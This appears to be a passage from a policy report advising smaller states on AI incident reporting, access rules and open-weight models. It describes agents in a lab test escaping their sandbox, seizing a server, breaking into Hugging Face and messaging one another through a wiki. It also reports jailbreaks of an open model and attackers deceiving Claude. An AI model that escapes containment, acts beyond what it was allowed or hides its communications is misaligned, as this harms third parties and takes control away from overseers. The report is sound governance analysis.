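> 2. The events are: (a) a model contributes to a death, a serious injury or a major disruption of an essential service; (b) a model or agent enters another party's computer system without permission; (c) someone takes a closed model's weights without permission; (d) a model gives a user substantial help towards a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon; (e) a model or agent defeats a control meant to contain it, even if nobody is harmed.
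>
> 3. The first report is due within 24 hours for events (a) to (d) and within 72 hours for event (e). Time runs from when anyone working on safety or security for the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect the event. A full report is due within 15 days, and updates are due as new facts emerge.
>
> 4. If a developer fails to report, the regulator may fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Making a report is not an admission of fault.

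Event (a) is the only trigger that requires harm. The others follow the World Health Organization's rule for smallpox, which Gomez and colleagues take as a model. Under that rule, a country must notify the organisation of a single case without waiting to see how many people fall ill.

The words "wherever it happens" will bring in reports about events with no visible local connection. This is tolerable because there are only a few frontier developers, and most already have to write similar reports for the EU or California. The state should accept those reports instead of designing its own form. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has published a template for incidents involving models with systemic risk.

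### The Hugging Face case under the clause

OpenAI's technical report on the break-in gives enough dates to test the clause. The models were taking a test of their hacking ability with some safeguards off. They were supposed to have no access to the open internet, but they found a way to reach it and looked for the answers on Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

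| Date in 2026 | What happened | First report due under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents in training reach the internet against the rules | About 29 May, as event (e) |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents misusing a server in the test environment. They let the test continue | 30 June, as event (e) |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of that server, and take it offline | 8 July, as event (e) |
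| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None yet, because OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | None yet |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its own agents and tells Hugging Face | 21 July, as event (b) |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | |

A government outside the EU would have learned of the break-in at Hugging Face on 16 July, three days after it ended, from the company's blog. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. The government would have learned which model it was on 21 July, from OpenAI's public announcement.

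The EU probably heard only slightly earlier. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before they became public, according to the unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, so the AI Office could have had at most about a day's head start.

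The clause's 24-hour duty would have given a smaller state no more than that, but the alternatives are slower. Counting from 20 July, the Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and California's law would have allowed fifteen, though it might not have covered the event because nobody was hurt.

The near-miss duty could have helped more. A report on 8 July would have arrived three days before the break-in began. It would not have mentioned Hugging Face, and no smaller state could have ordered OpenAI to stop. But OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and an official reading the report could have asked what had changed. OpenAI had removed the shared password and blocked the paths it knew about, but the agents then found another flaw. A sceptical question might have led OpenAI to pause the tests for longer, or OpenAI might have answered confidently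 and continued.

It is less certain that OpenAI would have reported the earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff judged on 27 June that the test could continue. OpenAI also says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications in early July. The clause therefore starts the reporting period when anyone working on safety or security has grounds for suspicion, not when the matter reaches an executive.

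#### Whether EU law required the report

The AI Act exempts research, and the break-in happened during an internal test of a model that was not for sale. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers models that escape a test. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A smaller state can settle the question in its own law by adding the words "including during testing and internal use" to the reporting requirement.

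The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's case concerns a Claude model that reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that such events could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission proceeds on that theory, it may establish that the act covers tests run by laboratories, which would help every country that relies on EU enforcement.

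OpenAI appears to read its duty narrowly. Independent researchers said publicly in September that its agents had also tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI says the agents used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission told Euractiv that it had received no formal report of this.

In another case, OpenAI's agents filled a German-language wiki with messages to one another. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the company reported this to the Commission, but Euractiv writes that it did not. Euractiv is probably right, since it asked the Commission directly. Outsiders should be able to check this in a small public register that lists the developer, the type of event, and the dates of the event and the report. Such a register would cost almost nothing and need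 not reveal how an attack worked. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries' reporting systems partly on whether they publish such records.

### Which near misses to report

None of the twenty jurisdictions has a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest for developers. Hennis explains that a company under the Code uses near misses to look for risks and to decide whether its safety framework still holds. The AI Office may learn of a near miss through an updated safety document, but only if the company concludes that the near miss seriously undermines its case for the model's safety. Korea's financial guidance leaves less to the company's judgement because it calls for a report if there is concern that a serious incident may occur.

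Korea's wording would need some limit to work for frontier developers. Agents often try forbidden shortcuts, and most attempts fail. At the rate Anthropic found for Mythos 5.1, a hundred million completions could produce up to ten thousand reports. Three officials could not read that many and would probably miss the important one.

The clause therefore covers only cases in which a model defeats a control meant to contain it. An agent that gets onto the internet from a sealed test would qualify, but one that tries and fails would not. Developers could summarise failed attempts every quarter, by type and number, because a sudden rise would justify questions even if no single attempt did.

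Gomez and colleagues propose a framework that an office could use to sort the reports it receives. Its eight criteria determine whether the office escalates a report to other countries, sends an alert, or discards it. The office would immediately escalate any event that involves help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, or a developer losing control of its model, regardless of the harm. For other events, the decision would depend on how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, and whether related incidents share a cause.

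Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten documented cases. Five led to escalation, including the espionage campaign of 2025. Two led to an alert. One of these was an exposed database from which researchers obtained about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes, apparently before anyone did serious damage with it. The other three were discarded, including an alleged ricin poisoning plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a role. Ten cases, which the team chose and judged itself, cannot establish how often the framework would be wrong. But the ricin case reveals a weakness, because an office that insists on proof of AI involvement will discard cases in which only the developer could supply that proof. The office should therefore ask the developer before closing the file.

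### Using a channel that already exists

A state of a few million people should have its cyber agency take AI incident reports, rather than open a separate office, if the agency already answers the phone at night. Incidents can run through a weekend, as the Hugging Face break-in did from a Saturday to a Monday. The agency will also know which hospitals and power companies to call and will already be familiar to them.

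Of the 27 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, eight use an existing channel in this way, from financial crime, cybersecurity, data and health breaches, or online safety. The weakness is that the channel's existing trigger may not cover an AI incident, such as the bank's assistant giving out advice on pathogens without leaking any data. India avoided part of this problem by adding AI-assisted exploitation to the events that must be reported to its cyber agency within six hours. A smaller state can go further and require reports to its cyber desk for all five triggers in the model clause.

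The desk will lack the expertise to judge some reports. A cyber officer cannot tell whether a chatbot's answer about a virus is dangerous, so the agency needs a named contact at the health ministry and another in the police. The police contact is also needed for threats to life that don't count as AI incidents. Gomez and colleagues' framework excluded three cases, one of which was an allegation that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case did not meet their definition of an AI incident because the AI had not caused the attack, but a developer that sees a threat to life still has information the police may need. A state that wants such warnings should require them under police law, with separate privacy safeguards.

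Domestic organisations should also have a duty to report incidents, as developers do. A hospital or bank that is attacked should report it within hours, even if it cannot tell whether a model was involved. If the attacker used an open-weight model, the victim may be the only one who can report anything.

### Penalties and protection for those who report

Companies may not report incidents if they fear punishment, or if they know they will face no consequences for staying silent. India's planned national incident database carries no threat of penalty, and an Indian committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach to encourage timely disclosure". Aviation has long investigated near misses without assigning blame, but airlines work under regulators who can ground their aircraft, and they have decades of evidence that shared reports make flying safer. A smaller state lacks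 both that kind of power over a foreign AI developer and similar evidence that sharing reports makes AI safer.

The Code of Practice takes a middle course by stating that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but this gives companies less protection than it seems to. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face case and may now face a formal investigation over it, while nobody has announced any proceeding over the wiki. A cautious lawyer could conclude that reporting attracts attention. Silence would hardly have helped OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, though, because Hugging Face had already made the incident public.

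The best compromise is to punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself. A regulator could promise not to use a prompt, honest report of a near miss as evidence for a fine, and keep the full penalty for a developer that hides one. For a serious incident, a prompt report could only reduce the fine. A company that twice lets an agent run uncontrolled in a hospital's network should not escape a penalty by reporting it promptly.

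Incident reports cannot come only from developers, because developers decide what to look for and how to classify what they find. Independent researchers uncovered the RubyGems case about four months after it happened. Employees may learn of incidents sooner, and California's law protects certain staff of frontier developers who report serious dangers. In the EU, anyone can report suspected breaches through an online complaint tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

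A smaller state such as Estonia or New Zealand can give some protection to people who report incidents at foreign AI companies, although it cannot stop a company in San Francisco from firing an engineer who does so. It can accept anonymous reports, keep names out of its files and bar its courts from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who warned it in good faith. It can also make retaliation by the company an offence wherever it has jurisdiction. Some anonymous reports will be mistaken or motivated by grudges, so the office that receives them should look for supporting evidence before acting, unless lives are in immediate danger.

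### Patterns that no single report shows

Every duty that Schwab and colleagues found requires one organisation to report on its own model, service or deployment, and none requires anyone to combine reports from several developers. If models from five companies each have two minor failures with the same cause, all ten may fall below the reporting threshold, in which case no authority will see the connection.

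Small countries are especially likely to miss such patterns. Suppose a fault seriously harms 100 people a year around the world, and one in 200 of the model's users live in a certain small state. That state will see one case every two years on average. The chance of three or more in one year, enough to make an official suspicious, is about 1.4 percent. A group of states with a tenth of the world's users would average ten cases a year and see at least three almost every year.

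The Hugging Face case shows the same problem with only two companies. For four days after its announcement, Hugging Face held evidence of a break-in by an unknown model while OpenAI held records of its own agents' behaviour. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data. The companies connected the evidence on 20 July, when they found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials and outside account. An office that had received reports of both OpenAI's near misses and the break-in might have connected them sooner.

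The EU's law on digital resilience in finance has a usable rule for combining reports, which requires firms to assess related incidents with the same root cause together. The law also sets measurable thresholds, such as effects on more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients. The percentage suits a small country better, since 100,000 clients would be one in fifty people in a state of five million.

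Some harms cannot be counted as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. In a country with a million weekly users, that share would be 700 people. These figures do not establish that the chatbot caused the problem. A report on each conversation would be useless and intrusive, so Gomez and colleagues propose that developers measure the rate continuously and report when it rises above an agreed level. This first requires common definitions, which do not exist yet, and enough data to know what level is normal. In the meantime, a small state could ask for national totals so that its health ministry at least knows the scale.

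To be combined, reports must also describe incidents in the same way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, its context and the harm it caused. The European Commission has said it is seeking to align its own approach with the framework. A smaller state should use those criteria for the full report rather than invent its own form. Twenty-nine fields are too many for the first 24 hours, when the office mainly needs to know what happened, whether it is still happening, who is at risk and whom to call. Shared criteria don't make countries share their reports, so the state's law should also allow the office to pass reports to foreign counterparts without asking the developer's permission each time.

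### The first three days

The EU unit with enforcement powers over frontier models had 36 people when those powers began in August, according to The Next Web. A small state may have two or three people on duty, so they need to know in advance what to do.

In the first few hours, the duty officer confirms receipt, notes the time and asks whether the model is still running. The officer then asks for details that possible victims can use to check their own systems, such as the accounts the agent used, the addresses it connected from and the software flaws it exploited. The cyber agency passes these details in confidence to local organisations that might be at risk. After the July break-in, a ministry that kept private data on Hugging Face would have needed to change its passwords that day, before anyone could explain why the agents had attacked.

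On the second day, the office compares the report with others from home and abroad and contacts its counterparts. It also asks the developer which details are confirmed and which are guesses, because early reports are often wrong about the scale of an incident. For example, a week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. An office that had closed the file on 22 July would not have recorded those four accounts.

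By the end of the third day, someone senior should decide whether to escalate the report, discard it or issue an alert, and whether to tell the public. If the danger continues, the minister can consider a temporary order against the model. If it has passed, the office sets a date for the full report and names the official who will read it. The office should also tell the developer what it did with the information, because companies soon stop taking care over reports that seem to get no response.

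### When a report can still limit harm

A report can only limit future harm, so its value depends on how much time passes between someone noticing the danger and the damage occurring. That time is probably longest for biological weapons, because a person who has received dangerous advice from a model may still need months to obtain materials and make them work. A report in the first week gives the police a real chance to intervene. This is the strongest argument for requiring reports within 24 hours, even if no harm has occurred.

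Cyberattacks leave less time for a warning to help, though a slow campaign can leave enough. An early warning during the ten days Anthropic spent mapping the 2025 espionage operation might have kept the attackers out of some targets. The Hugging Face break-in lasted three days and ended a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have reported it in time to stop it. Prompt reports could still protect other people whose passwords were exposed and other organisations that used the same vulnerable software.

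Sexual deepfakes leave almost no time for a report to prevent harm. Gomez and colleagues cite figures showing that Grok, a chatbot whose image tool many people used to make them, produced about 6,700 an hour at its peak. A report filed the next morning would have come after tens of thousands had been made. It could help to get the tool changed and support a prosecution, but it could do little for the people already depicted.

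## Controlling who can offer and use a powerful model

Indonesia cut off access to Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual deepfakes, and restored it three weeks later after the company promised changes. This was an access rule, which sets who may offer, host or use a model and on what conditions. A government can write such rules in advance as conditions on the provider. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a service, have local networks block it, or put duties on firms that host models or rent out computing power. These rules work much better on closed models than on open weights, which anyone can copy.

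### Conditions on the provider

Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos is a form of tiered access. Anthropic designed the check that Mythos customers must pass and can drop it whenever it likes. A state that wants one to last needs a statute that binds foreign providers and a list of dangerous functions that a minister can amend. The core could be short:

A state could let a minister list AI functions for restricted access by regulation, but only on evidence that a function gives substantial help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Providers and resellers could then offer a listed function only to customers whose identity they had checked and who had shown a professional need for it. Providers would have to accept proof of identity from a bank, a professional register or the national digital identity system, and could not keep copies of documents. They would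 have to decide on each application within ten working days and give reasons for any refusal, which the applicant could ask the regulator to review.

Paragraph 2 exempts ordinary use from identity checks. For example, imagine a service with a million users in the country, 100 of whom intend serious harm, and a check that turns away 90 percent of dangerous users and, by mistake, 1 percent of everyone else. If the provider checks every user, it turns away 90 dangerous users and about 10,000 honest ones. If it checks only the 2,000 people who ask for a listed function, 50 of whom are dangerous, it turns away 45 dangerous users and about 20 honest ones. The 50 dangerous users who never applied can still use the ordinary service, so the model's safeguards have to hold against them.

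Even then, the burden on honest users is uneven. A large bank will pass any check, but a freelance security researcher may have no employer to vouch for the same work, and a recent immigrant may lack the required documents. Many people would also rather not let a foreign company keep a record linking their name to everything they ask a chatbot. The approach in paragraph 3 eases that last problem, and Estonia could apply it cheaply because its residents already use a state-issued digital identity.

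Anthropic went further in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper Anthropic itself published. Defenders outside the programme benefited when someone repaired software they used, but they could not run the model on their own systems. A state that makes vetting compulsory should therefore ensure that its hospitals and power companies can apply for access.

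Vetting can fail in several ways. The operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and a state-backed group can register a real firm with real directors. Others will buy or steal a vetted customer's account. The provider should monitor how vetted customers use the listed functions, because the person using an account six months later may not be the person who passed the identity check.

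Age limits have a similar weakness. Indonesia now restricts children's use of social media, and by mid-September 2026 X had locked 250,000 of an estimated 7 million accounts belonging to under-16s, or less than 4 percent, as Wisesa (2026) reported in *Menkomdigi*. Like a social network, a chatbot provider must either trust a typed birth date or ask every adult for proof of age. Age limits make sense for sexual content and companion chatbots, but they offer almost no protection against capable attackers, who are usually adults.

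A regional limit relies on a customer's internet address, phone number and payment card. A virtual private network gets round the address check by sending traffic through another country, and a foreign reseller can get round all three checks. The checks are also hard to introduce quickly. When the American order of June 2026 required licences for foreign users, Anthropic could not quickly tell them from domestic users and switched the models off for everybody, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Unless a smaller state is willing to lose the whole service, it should give a provider several weeks to introduce a regional limit.

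### Orders to restrict, withdraw or block a service

A government can order a company to restrict its service by turning off one function, such as editing photographs, or to withdraw the whole service from the country. Either order requires some authority over the company. The government can also block the service without the company's help by having local internet providers cut off access to it and app stores remove it, but this requires legal power over those providers and stores.

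Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act against Grok (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*). The Philippines followed with a temporary block, according to LexisNexis. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI then closed ChatGPT to Italy.

| Case | What the authority objected to and demanded | Time without access | What the company did |
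|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | No proper notice or legal basis for using personal data, and no age check. It demanded all of these | About four weeks | Published a fuller privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and asked users to confirm their age |
| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | Sexual images made without consent. It demanded compliance with Indonesian law | About three weeks | Promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for incidents |
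| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Obscene and non-consensual images, including of women and minors. It demanded preventive measures and compliance with Malaysian law | 12 days | Confirmed that it had added preventive and security measures |

The information in the Indonesian row comes from MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) and Business Today (2026). The information in the Malaysian row comes from The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026) and Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

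X answered both governments within weeks, but it was also under pressure from Britain, where the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the company at about the same time. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nobody can tell how much of the change resulted from the two blocks. Unlike a block, an investigation leaves honest users connected while it runs, though the harm may continue as well.

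The process for restoring access was weaker than the blocks. Malaysia's regulator did not say what the new measures were, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). Indonesia restored access on conditions, and the official in charge called X's letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", according to Antara News. He also said the ministry could reassess the arrangement at any time, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*. Those terms are sensible, but X's letter does not prove that a filter works.

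A regulator could run its own test before lifting a block. Its staff might ask Grok 500 times to undress adult volunteers in photographs, using ordinary accounts and varied wording. If Grok refused all 500 requests, the true failure rate for requests of that kind would probably be below 0.6 percent. Two people could do this in a few days and repeat it every month.

A block puts less pressure on a company that does not care about the market. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. OpenAI, by contrast, had wanted its Italian users back. A developer might also respond more slowly to New Zealand because it has far fewer people than Italy, Indonesia or Malaysia.

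#### What a block costs

Blocks can long outlast their purpose. Indonesia lifted its block on Reddit, a discussion site, in July 2026, after 11 years (Antara News, *Indonesia lifts 11-year Reddit ban after regulatory compliance*, 2026). Governments can also extend the power to other uses. Two Indonesian groups, SAFEnet and Remotivi, counted 127 pieces of social media content restricted or removed by 8 November 2026, up from 73 two months earlier. They attribute 94 of them to requests from the ministry that blocked Grok (*Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia*, 2026). The ministry says it is willing to compare its records with theirs and is preparing a system of public notice.

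Blocking a model can also do damage that blocking a website would not, because unrelated services may depend on the model. A clinic's dictation software, for example, may run on the same model as a chatbot that makes deepfakes. Blocking only the chatbot's website leaves the model available through other companies' products, while blocking every connection to the developer also cuts off the clinic's dictation. In either case, anyone with a virtual private network can still reach the chatbot, and an attacker abroad is unaffected.

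Some orders are more urgent than others. Indonesia gives platforms four hours to act on an order to block content, and the content's owner may object (Hutasoit, 2026, *Aturan Takedown Konten 4 Jam Lewat Kepmen, Komdigi Buka Suara*). Four hours is reasonable for one abusive image, but a hospital could not replace a model that quickly.

The Italian, Indonesian and Malaysian authorities acted on grounds of privacy or obscenity, which would not cover a model that gives its users working cyberattacks. A state's statute therefore needs a separate ground for orders, such as a serious incident or a failed test. It should require the minister to try the narrowest order first and to state what the company must do to restore the service. Named essential users should get time to switch. The 30-day limit proposed for temporary orders after an accident abroad would also suit blocks, with a court deciding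 on any extension. That would have ended the Reddit block, or at least required someone to justify it every few months.

### Duties on hosts and computing providers

A host runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it, while a computing provider rents out machines and lets the customer decide what to run. Most existing AI duties fall on firms other than the developer, so a duty on hosts would fit the way many states already regulate. It would also need no extraterritorial reach when the host's offices and machines are in the country.

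Hosts matter most for open-weight models. AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer detect misuse, improve the safeguards, control who has access or withdraw the model. A host can still do all four with its own customers, because their requests pass through its machines. The law can therefore treat a host much like the developer of a closed model. The host would have to filter requests for listed functions, check the identity of anyone who needs them, report serious incidents, and switch a model off within a day of a valid order.

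Many of the hosts that serve a small country will be foreign, so the conditions on providers should cover any host that sells to local customers. Small domestic hosts would bear the highest cost per customer, and some might close. The state could reduce that risk by providing a free standard filter and exempting universities that run models only for their own staff and students.

Computing providers know much less, because they can see who is paying and how many machines that customer uses but should not read what the customer runs. Their practical duty is to verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, keep the records for a few years, and cut off a customer when a court or regulator orders it.

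"Large" is difficult to define. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would fill the memory of about 15 chips with 192 gigabytes each. Engineers often store models at half that size with little loss in quality, and the model would then barely fit on eight such chips. Eight chips fit in one server, which start-ups and university departments routinely rent. A threshold low enough to cover someone running Kimi K3 would therefore also require checks on many honest customers. The checks would be light, though, since most of these customers already pay by company card or invoice.

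The customer can also rent computing power abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 percent to China, and the remaining 18 percent or so to all other countries. A smaller state's rule on computing providers would mainly help its police investigate crimes committed on local machines. The rule could prevent much more if the United States also adopted it.

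Cheaper hardware will weaken both duties over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. Someone who can run a model on a home computer needs neither a host nor a rented server.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Government or developer controls on a closed model work only until a model with similar abilities is released with open weights. An ability that only vetted customers have this spring may be free to download by autumn. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June 2026 that access limits could no longer keep offensive cyber abilities from malicious groups.

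How long a government has before open-weight models catch up with closed ones depends on what is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a general index of ability. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, a lag of about three months.

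That figure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The gap on the day the weights came out, 4 November, was only 64 days, and this number is more useful to a government that wants to know how much warning it will get. Among the other models Raschka lists, the gap at release ranged from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

The lag in cyber ability is longer. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, in a comparison that Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scored 160. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, while GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165) were both released in April. They warn that some scores depend on only a few tests. GLM-5.3's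 weights had been out for more than a month by the time of the comparison, so the gap at release was closer to five months.

AISI's measurements agree fairly well with that. In July 2026 it estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. In a later test, reported in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the open-weight Kimi model performed about as well as the closed Claude model from June on three simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out in November, so it was again about five months behind on cyberattacks, compared with two months on Raschka's general index.

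Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, but not on those in a private one.

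#### How much warning that gives a state

The clock starts when a closed model with a dangerous new ability comes out. A government then needs time to recognise the danger and tell the organisations at risk, so:

warning = lag until comparable weights are public + notice before the closed model's release − time to recognise the danger.

Suppose recognition takes 30 days. The release gate described earlier would add 28 calendar days, because the developer files its results 20 working days before release.

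| Lag used | Length of lag | Warning without early notice | Warning with early notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days | 34 days | 62 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyber ability | About 150 days | About 120 days | About 148 days |
| Upper end of AISI's July estimate for cyber ability | About 210 days | About 180 days | About 208 days |

Four months is a reasonable planning figure for cyberattacks. That is long enough to brief hospitals, repair the most exposed systems and amend a regulation, but rarely long enough to pass a law or replace old equipment. A cautious government would make sure it could complete its most urgent measures within a month. Early notice helps most when the lag is short, and in the first row it almost doubles the warning time.

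The actual warning time could be longer or shorter than these figures. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so requiring them to report dangerous abilities found during internal use could give earlier warning. If someone stole a closed model's weights, the warning period would end at once. AISI also cautions that its measurements cover only cyber ability, and a government should not assume it would have four months to prepare for a model that gives comparable help with biological weapons.

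### What the law can still reach

After a model's weights are public, a state can still regulate hosts, commercial deployers and its own purchases. The most important rule for deployers is that a company that builds an open-weight model into a product should take on the duties a closed model's developer would have had, including filtering dangerous requests, keeping records and reporting incidents. Otherwise, a local firm could avoid all of these duties by switching from a closed model to an open one.

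The deployer can't rely on the model's built-in refusals for that work. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts with simple techniques, which never worked on Anthropic's Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but other testers have found similar problems. The older GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI also says that anyone with the weights can often undo refusal training easily.

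Public agencies can use their contracts to require outside filters and name the exact model versions they accept. The pension agency in the earlier example had to repeat its tests because the developer replaced the model. With open weights, it could have kept the tested version for as long as it liked, without any personal data leaving its own machines.

A state has almost no control over private downloads of a model. It can make it a crime to use a model to attack a network, as most states already do. It could also ban possession of certain weights, but enforcing the ban would mean searching people's computers for files that are easy to rename, encrypt or keep abroad.

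### The dispute over restricting open weights

The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made the dispute over open-weight models public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains why Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, favored publishing the weights. Demand was so high that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines and help Moonshot compete with American laboratories that keep theirs private.

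Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, takes the other side in *The state of open source AI* (2026), a report first issued that July. In the September edition, Mozilla's chief technology officer describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A Swiss public consortium has also trained a national model and released everything, including the training data. These examples are probably the best argument for openness for small countries, because foreign companies have little reason to build such models.

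These statements all come from companies with a commercial or reputational interest in the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to free models, Moonshot gains customers from them, and Mozilla has built its reputation on open software. Ball's wording is about the kind of economy that open weights might produce, and a government can learn little about security from it.

The security argument for restriction is that publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can quickly add a filter, but after an open release it can only warn people. In one test, Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 published security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached the browser's more than 200 million users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

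Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, disputes how much harm follows from such abilities. He first argued, over a month after GLM-5.3 became public, that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had accidentally been released openly in April. He thinks incidents would have accelerated rather than jumped suddenly. He points out that an attacker with Epoch's Firefox exploit would still have to set up a website and get victims to visit it.

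A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people began to call "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view but admits that he is nervous about it, that he is not a cyber expert and that "fine" may have been the wrong word. His evidence was always thin, since a month is too short to judge what attackers will do with a new tool. But the predictions of disaster haven't come true so far, and Fasano and colleagues concede that open-weight models can also help defenders.

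The US government debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban by a smaller state acting alone would do more harm than good, because local researchers, hospitals and language projects would lose the models while attackers abroad kept their copies. The case for restriction is stronger for the countries where the models are developed, because those countries can impose rules on a developer before it releases a model.

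A more modest option is for smaller states to ask developers to wait between launching a model as a service and publishing its weights. Moonshot planned an 11-day gap for Kimi K3, and British and American testers used it to publish a first assessment. A 60-day gap would allow more thorough testing and give defenders more time to use the model while its developer could still switch it off. Developers would lose some launch publicity, but everyone who wants the weights for honest purposes would still get them.

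## Protecting critical systems and keeping access for defenders

A state can still limit the damage when an attacker is beyond the law's reach or is running a model that nobody can recall. Attacks on Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, showed in 2022 how large that damage can be. In April a ransomware gang, which locks an organisation's data and demands payment, broke into the finance ministry and then other public bodies. The ministry shut down its tax and customs systems, and traders went back to paper forms. In May the government declared a national emergency. At the end of that month a second attack forced the public health service to switch off its digital records, and patients missed appointments.

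The attackers did not need a frontier model. A shortage of skilled people has so far limited the number of such attacks, but Woodward and Rogoyski expect AI to remove much of that limit. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations such as hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of these companies sell AI or security products, so they benefit from alarm. But in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand, had also spoken of months rather than years.

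### Listing the services that matter most

A cyber agency with ten staff cannot protect every network in the country. It has to decide which services to protect first, based on how many people depend on each one, how soon an interruption would hurt them and what they could use instead. A water plant ranks near the top because people need water within a day or two and have few substitutes, while a land registry ranks lower because it can usually close for a week.

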